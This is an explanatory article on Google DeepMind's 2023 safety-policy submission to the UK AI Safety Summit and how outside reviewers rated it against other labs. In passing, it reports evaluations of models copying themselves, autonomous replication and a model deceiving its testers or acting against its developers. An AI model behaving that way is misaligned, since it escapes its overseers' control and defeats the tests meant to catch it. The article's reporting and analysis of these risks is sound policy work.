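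Google DeepMind did not explain what patterns it looked for in people's conversations with Bard, how long it kept the records, or when it would ban someone. By October 2026, Google had given this topic its own section in the Argon report, "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement".

### Security

Google DeepMind trains and stores its models on Google's infrastructure, so they have the same defences as Google's other products. Staff monitor these systems around the clock, and a dedicated team looks for threats from insiders. Google was an early user of "zero-trust" security, in which a computer isn't trusted just because it is inside the company's network. Its engineers also use fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of strange input to see what breaks. Other teams carry out mock attacks and regular audits, sometimes with outside experts.

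Google had also recently published its Secure AI Framework, a general guide for companies and governments on protecting AI systems. Google DeepMind planned to build on it for frontier models, but gave no details.

The section whose title includes "Securing Model Weights" contains very little about weights. The company's clearest statement on the subject is in its section on capability scaling, where it said it was strengthening its defences against theft of weights that posed "significant misuse risks". It did not say how many employees could copy a model's weights or what kind of attacker it expected to stop.

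Google's general security was probably among the best in the industry. But ordinary security mostly limits the damage after a break-in, for example by changing stolen passwords, and a company cannot take back stolen model weights. There are good reasons not to publish details of one's defences, but Google DeepMind could have stated its security goal without helping attackers, as it did in 2024 and 2025 by tying its recommendations to a public scale of security levels.

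### Watermarks, metadata and fingerprints

Google DeepMind described three ways to identify AI-generated material.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Status in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Software hides a pattern in the content itself, and a detector looks for it later | Heavy editing can destroy the pattern, and attackers may find ways around it | SynthID, a test version for images, open to some Google Cloud customers |
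| Metadata | Software attaches a note to the file, saying that AI made it and which model | Anyone can remove the note or take a screenshot | Planned for images from Google's models |
| Logged fingerprint | The company computes a short code from the content when a model makes it, then compares later files with its log | It finds only material in the log | Under exploration, with no product named |

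Google DeepMind stated weaknesses only for watermarks. The other weaknesses in the table follow from how the methods work. It called the fingerprints "digital signatures", which is confusing because that term usually means a cryptographic proof of who produced a file. The fingerprints work more like a reverse image search, in which similar pictures have similar codes.

SynthID was the most developed of the three. Google launched it in August 2023 for customers using its image generator, Imagen. The watermark could survive basic changes to a picture, but was not "foolproof against extreme image manipulations". Google DeepMind said it was building watermarking and similar techniques into its generative models from the start, but did not say when text, audio and video would have them.

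The company also had a detector that identified speech generated by one of its own audio models with 98.6 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the recordings it flagged could be real if fakes were rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 recordings are fake, and the detector is right 98.6 per cent of the time about both real and fake ones. It would catch about 99 of the fakes but also flag about 139 real recordings.

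All of these methods depend on developers choosing to use them. A picture without a watermark may come from a camera or from another company's model. Google DeepMind accepted that technical tools could solve only part of the problem, and also recommended public education and rules for groups such as advertisers.

### Research

Google DeepMind had teams working full-time on AI ethics, safety and governance. Some studied how to make systems robust, protect private data and trace AI-generated material. Others worked on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A third group studied AI's effects on society. It had published a survey of the risks of language models months before chatbots became widely available, and had just proposed testing AI at three levels: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society.

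As part of its Digital Futures Project, Google had announced a $20 million fund that summer for think tanks and universities studying questions such as AI's effects on jobs and global security.

The company gave no figures for its safety research, such as staff numbers, budgets or computing power, so it is hard to tell how much priority the work had. When Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, signed the 2025 letter, he asked how much of Google's investment in AI went into public safety and how much into computing power.

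A year after the submission, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described one part of this work more clearly in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024). They were part of the company's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The team had branches for alignment and frontier safety.

### Training data

The shortest section is about data. Google DeepMind said it trained its general models on publicly available material, open datasets, data of its own and data it licensed from others. A team that wanted to use new data had to go through a set process:

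1. The team sends a "data ingestion request" to a dedicated data team.
2. Reviewers check where the data came from, what it contains and what its licence allows, with advice from research, ethics, security, commercial and legal staff. They also check that its collection complied with Google's AI Principles.
3. Staff may change the data before anyone uses it, for example by filtering it to comply with the law.
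4. If the reviewers approve the request, the data team stores and catalogues the data and controls who can use or share it.
5. The teams involved record the review and any changes.

This process was already in use and applied to frontier models too. It gives the company a record of what went into a model and who approved it, which would help if a problem appeared later.

But the government had asked specifically about training data that could give a model harmful abilities. Google DeepMind did not say whether reviewers looked for such data, for example detailed instructions for making a pathogen more infectious. Its only example of filtering was about legal compliance. The section's title includes the word "Audit", but the section describes no checks by anyone outside the company.

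Later disclosures added little. In the 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google listed "safety filtering" as a step in preparing its data, but did not explain what it had removed or how it had checked that the filtering worked.

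## How outside reviewers compared it with other companies' submissions

Outside reviewers ranked the companies' submissions before the summit opened. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 75 per cent, level with Microsoft and behind only Anthropic. Other readers thought Google DeepMind's submission had almost no substance.

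### The CFI review

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at the University of Cambridge published the rapid review. The review's 15 scorers worked in fields such as AI safety, regulation and forecasting. They scored each company against *Emerging processes*, which divided the government's nine areas into 42 practices. A company got 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it "maybe" met and 0 for each it failed to meet, so the maximum score was 84. At least two people checked each score.

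| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Strongest on | Lost most on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | Capability scaling | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | Fairly even, with praise for its data process | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
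| Meta | 48% | 40 | Safety research | Security and misuse |

The reviewers published percentages, and the points column converts them to the nearest whole point.

The reviewers singled out Google DeepMind's data ingestion requests as new and notable. The company lost 21 points, mainly on capability scaling, because it had not yet published the policy it was preparing. The seven scaling practices are worth only 14 points in total, so it lost at least seven elsewhere.

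The narrow gap between second and third place means very little. One point is worth about 1.2 per cent, so OpenAI would have tied for second if the scorers had moved one practice from "maybe" to "meets". Anthropic's six-point lead is more meaningful, but three practices could account for all of it.

The reviewers also weighted every practice equally. Preparing to pause development earned the same two points as keeping staff up to date on security threats, and security as a whole carried more points than scaling. A company with no scaling policy and full marks elsewhere would have scored 70 points, or 83 per cent, and beaten Anthropic. That result is odd because the reviewers called the publication of scaling policies "a particular priority".

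The scorers also judged only what the companies had written, so a company would have lost no points for describing a process it never followed. Anthropic lost points on training data because it seems to have thought the government was asking about its users' data, so its low mark there is poor evidence about how it chose its training data. Amazon lost points for writing a short answer.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues treated the 42 practices as things companies should do, but the UK Government had offered them only as options. Google DeepMind's score of 75 per cent therefore does not mean that it had met three quarters of its obligations. The reviewers acknowledged that they had worked quickly, and they put their spreadsheet online so that readers could change the scores and see how the totals changed.

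The reviewers found that no company had prepared for the worst cases of misuse, for example by making sure it could withdraw a model quickly. Google DeepMind's plan to track deployments for this purpose was still only an idea. Every company got full marks for conducting safety research, which made the reviewers suspect that the government had worded that practice too loosely.

### Soares and Gray

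Nate Soares compared the same six answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Soares wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans, and would have given all six companies an F. He had only skimmed the documents, but Matthew Gray read them more closely and added his own ranking.

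| Reviewer | Order, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| CFI | Anthropic; well behind, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI together; well behind, Amazon; well behind, Meta |
| Soares | Anthropic, then OpenAI; well behind, Google DeepMind, then Microsoft; well behind, Amazon; well behind, Meta |
| Gray | OpenAI and Anthropic together; well behind, Google DeepMind; well behind, Microsoft, then Amazon; well behind, Meta |

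Soares thought that Anthropic and OpenAI at least gave lip service to many of the right priorities. He thought Google DeepMind did not do even that, and he classed its answer as "low-content corporate platitudes". In an earlier draft, he had ranked it below Microsoft's because he thought it reduced the subject to short-term problems such as bias.

Gray concluded that Google DeepMind did have catastrophes in mind. Its passage on bug bounties lists "misaligned or biassed behaviour" as something outsiders might report, which could look like playing down the danger, but the next item is an AI system that helps somebody "assemble a bioweapon". Gray thought the company's answers were at least as good as Microsoft's in all nine areas.

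Soares then moved Google DeepMind above Microsoft, but his published text still places Microsoft near or just above the lip-service bar and Google DeepMind below it.

Gray was a little unfair to Microsoft in writing that its submission never brings up biological risks. The long document mentions them once, in a plan for outside experts to test Microsoft's future models for dangerous capabilities, including some "related to biosecurity and cybersecurity". Google DeepMind's submission discusses biological risks several times, so Gray's ranking still holds.

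Gray also complained that Google DeepMind kept changing the subject from risks to benefits, though he accepted that a developer should weigh one against the other. His example was the company's use of AlphaFold's user numbers to illustrate monitoring. The long "AI for Good" section fits the same pattern.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI had that Google DeepMind lacked

Soares and Gray both rated OpenAI far above Google DeepMind, while CFI's scorers put the two companies one point apart. The companies' texts partly explain this.

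Anthropic was the only one of the six with a finished scaling policy. It had published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, more than five weeks before the answers came out. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms:

- ASL-1 models pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe. A system that only plays chess is an example.
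- ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities, but their help is too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's. Anthropic put its own model, Claude, here.
- ASL-3 models substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or can act on their own to a limited degree.
- ASL-4 and above had no definition yet.

Anthropic's levels are close to the spectrum of risk categories that Google DeepMind was exploring. But unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic had written down where the first boundaries lay. It had also committed, as Google DeepMind had not, to pause developing stronger models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level.

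Anthropic's boundaries were still loose, since two people could easily disagree about whether a model raises a risk "substantially". Soares complained that even the most conscientious developers gave only vague conditions for stopping.

OpenAI's scaling policy was no further along than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI wrote in *Frontier risk and preparedness* that its Risk-Informed Development Policy "will detail" its tests, safeguards and oversight. It planned to track persuasion, cyberattacks, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind was developing tests in almost the same four areas, and it had said more about how its scheme would work before, during and after training. On scaling alone, CFI's scorers had good reason to mark both companies down.

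OpenAI was ahead in testing for dangerous capabilities. It had results to report, while Google DeepMind was still "scoping" its own tests. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had asked outsiders to test whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or copy itself. They found that using it instead of a search engine sometimes saved several hours of weapons research, but that access to the model alone was not enough to produce a weapon. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found early versions ineffective at replicating themselves.

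OpenAI had also set itself a goal that outsiders could check, which was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. Gray called the plan "wildly unrealistic" but credited OpenAI with making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Google DeepMind described its alignment research without any target, date or budget.

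A third difference, which got less attention, was that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, while Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council only made recommendations. The board had already reviewed GPT-4. CFI's reviewers overlooked it when they wrote that Microsoft "simply refers" to OpenAI's unfinished policy on scaling. But the board did not decide whether to train a model, which was a large gap.

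OpenAI renamed its policy the Preparedness Framework and finished it five months before Google DeepMind published its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported on 18 December that OpenAI would rate each type of risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical.

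### Did Google DeepMind consider only misuse?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the policies after the summit, liked Google DeepMind's plan to classify models before training and to watch for unexpected strength during training. But he thought that nothing in the plan was binding and that it focused "entirely on misuse".

He was right that it was not binding, but his charge about misuse is too strong. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its introduction that models might cause harm nobody intended, and it had researchers working on alignment. In the section on scaling, it named autonomous replication as one of its four priorities for new tests. The government's paper treats that ability as a problem of control, meaning that a model might do things that neither its users nor its developers want.

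Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger when applied to safeguards. Strict security helps prevent a model from being stolen, and tracking its deployments helps a company withdraw it from people who abuse it. Google DeepMind also mentioned restrictions on using a model internally and a review before anyone extends its abilities. Both might help against a model that acted against its developers, but the company did not present them that way or explain what it would do if a model deceived its testers. It recognised loss of control as a danger and planned to test for part of it, but the safeguards it listed were mostly meant for other dangers.

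### Why the verdicts differed

CFI's scorers checked whether each answer matched the government's list, while Mowshowitz looked for commitments. Soares asked whether a company's plan would prevent a disaster if the company carried it out in full. Gray noted this difference in criteria at the time, pointing out that CFI's reviewers had not assessed whether the policies were good.

CFI's reviewers praised Google DeepMind's data requests because the government had asked about training data and the company described a real process. Soares thought controls on training data were "fine" but minor, so a good answer about them could do little to change his mind. On the risk categories, CFI's reviewers took off points because the policy was unfinished. A finished policy would still have failed Soares's test, because he believes that nobody can currently scale up frontier AI responsibly.

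The test of commitments is probably the most useful of these for a voluntary document. Matching submissions against a list rewards companies for writing at length. Soares's test depends on how dangerous one believes AI to be, so people who disagree about that will never agree on a grade. It is easier to settle whether a company has promised something specific, and outsiders can check such a promise later. Google DeepMind does worse on the commitments test than its 75 per cent score suggests.

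Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from the documents alone. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws in its AI, another offered up to $20,000, and Google DeepMind gave no figure. Gray asked whether the difference between the two amounts mattered, or whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less. He thought a proper comparison would have to look at what the companies had actually done.

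### Taking the companies' word for it

Soares went further, arguing that companies should be judged by how they behave and what happens as a result, and that every company will always say it is being careful enough. He proposed that panels of independent actuaries, the specialists who work out risks for insurers, estimate how much danger each developer creates. Governments could then use the estimates to decide whether to let a developer continue. In principle, the developer might also pay a kind of insurance premium to the people it puts at risk.

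The proposal would address the main weakness of the CFI review, that the companies supplied all the evidence. But actuaries usually work from records of past losses, and nobody has such records for the disasters Soares fears, so their figures would depend heavily on judgement. Unlike the companies, though, the actuaries would have no product to sell.

In *Figuring on Biggering*, Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy, reached a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite starting point. He dismissed the summit's main concern as "imaginary risks from magical technologies" and worried more about surveillance, workers' rights and misinformation. But he didn't trust companies to scale responsibly on their own either. Drawing on Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries, who thought the government's proposals were a good start, he argued that the people who build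 AI may be the worst placed to assess it, because all their incentives favour putting the assessment off.

Stilgoe also thought that companies were measuring the wrong thing. One car endangers the people near it, but thousands of cars pollute a city and force its planners to redesign it. On this view, an AI model's risk depends on what it can do, how many people use it and what they use it for. Google DeepMind accepted part of this, and its researchers had just proposed testing AI's effects on society. But its plan for future models sorted them by performance, so a model with modest abilities and a billion users could have ended up in the lowest category.

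Stilgoe wanted the government's planned AI Safety Institute to assess the risks, with help from a much wider range of people. He and Soares would probably disagree about almost everything such a body should study, which makes their agreement on the need for outside assessment more persuasive.

### How later studies rated Google

Two later studies scored Google against other companies, using different criteria and evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the American promises behind six of the UK's nine areas. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Google scored 23 out of 30 (76.7 per cent), third behind OpenAI with 25 and Anthropic with 24. The average was 53 per cent.

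The top companies' scores are again close. Two scorers worked separately and disagreed on about a quarter of their initial scores, then settled the differences with their colleagues. Only Google and Inflection got the point for giving safety teams real influence. Google got it because it builds those teams' assessments into its process before launch.

Google did not receive the point for having a programme to detect insider threats, which only Anthropic received, although Google DeepMind had told the UK government in 2023 that it had "a dedicated team for insider threat and abuse". The scorers either missed that statement or wanted more detail.

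Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set a much harder test in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind came fifth with 20 per cent. Anthropic came first with only 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Google DeepMind's drop from 75 per cent in the CFI review is therefore not evidence that its policies got worse.

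Meta, which had come last in all three of the 2023 rankings, scored 21 per cent in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, just ahead of Google DeepMind. They counted only what each company had written in its framework, and gave fewer marks for "may" than for "will". Meta's framework set out specific ways its models might cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The researchers noted that AI Lab Watch, a project that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

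Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four of the dangers the researchers looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. Its lowest score was for governance, where its 12 per cent was the third-lowest of the 12 companies. In 2023 it had described its review bodies more fully than almost any of its other safety work, but the researchers gave no credit here for a description in another document.
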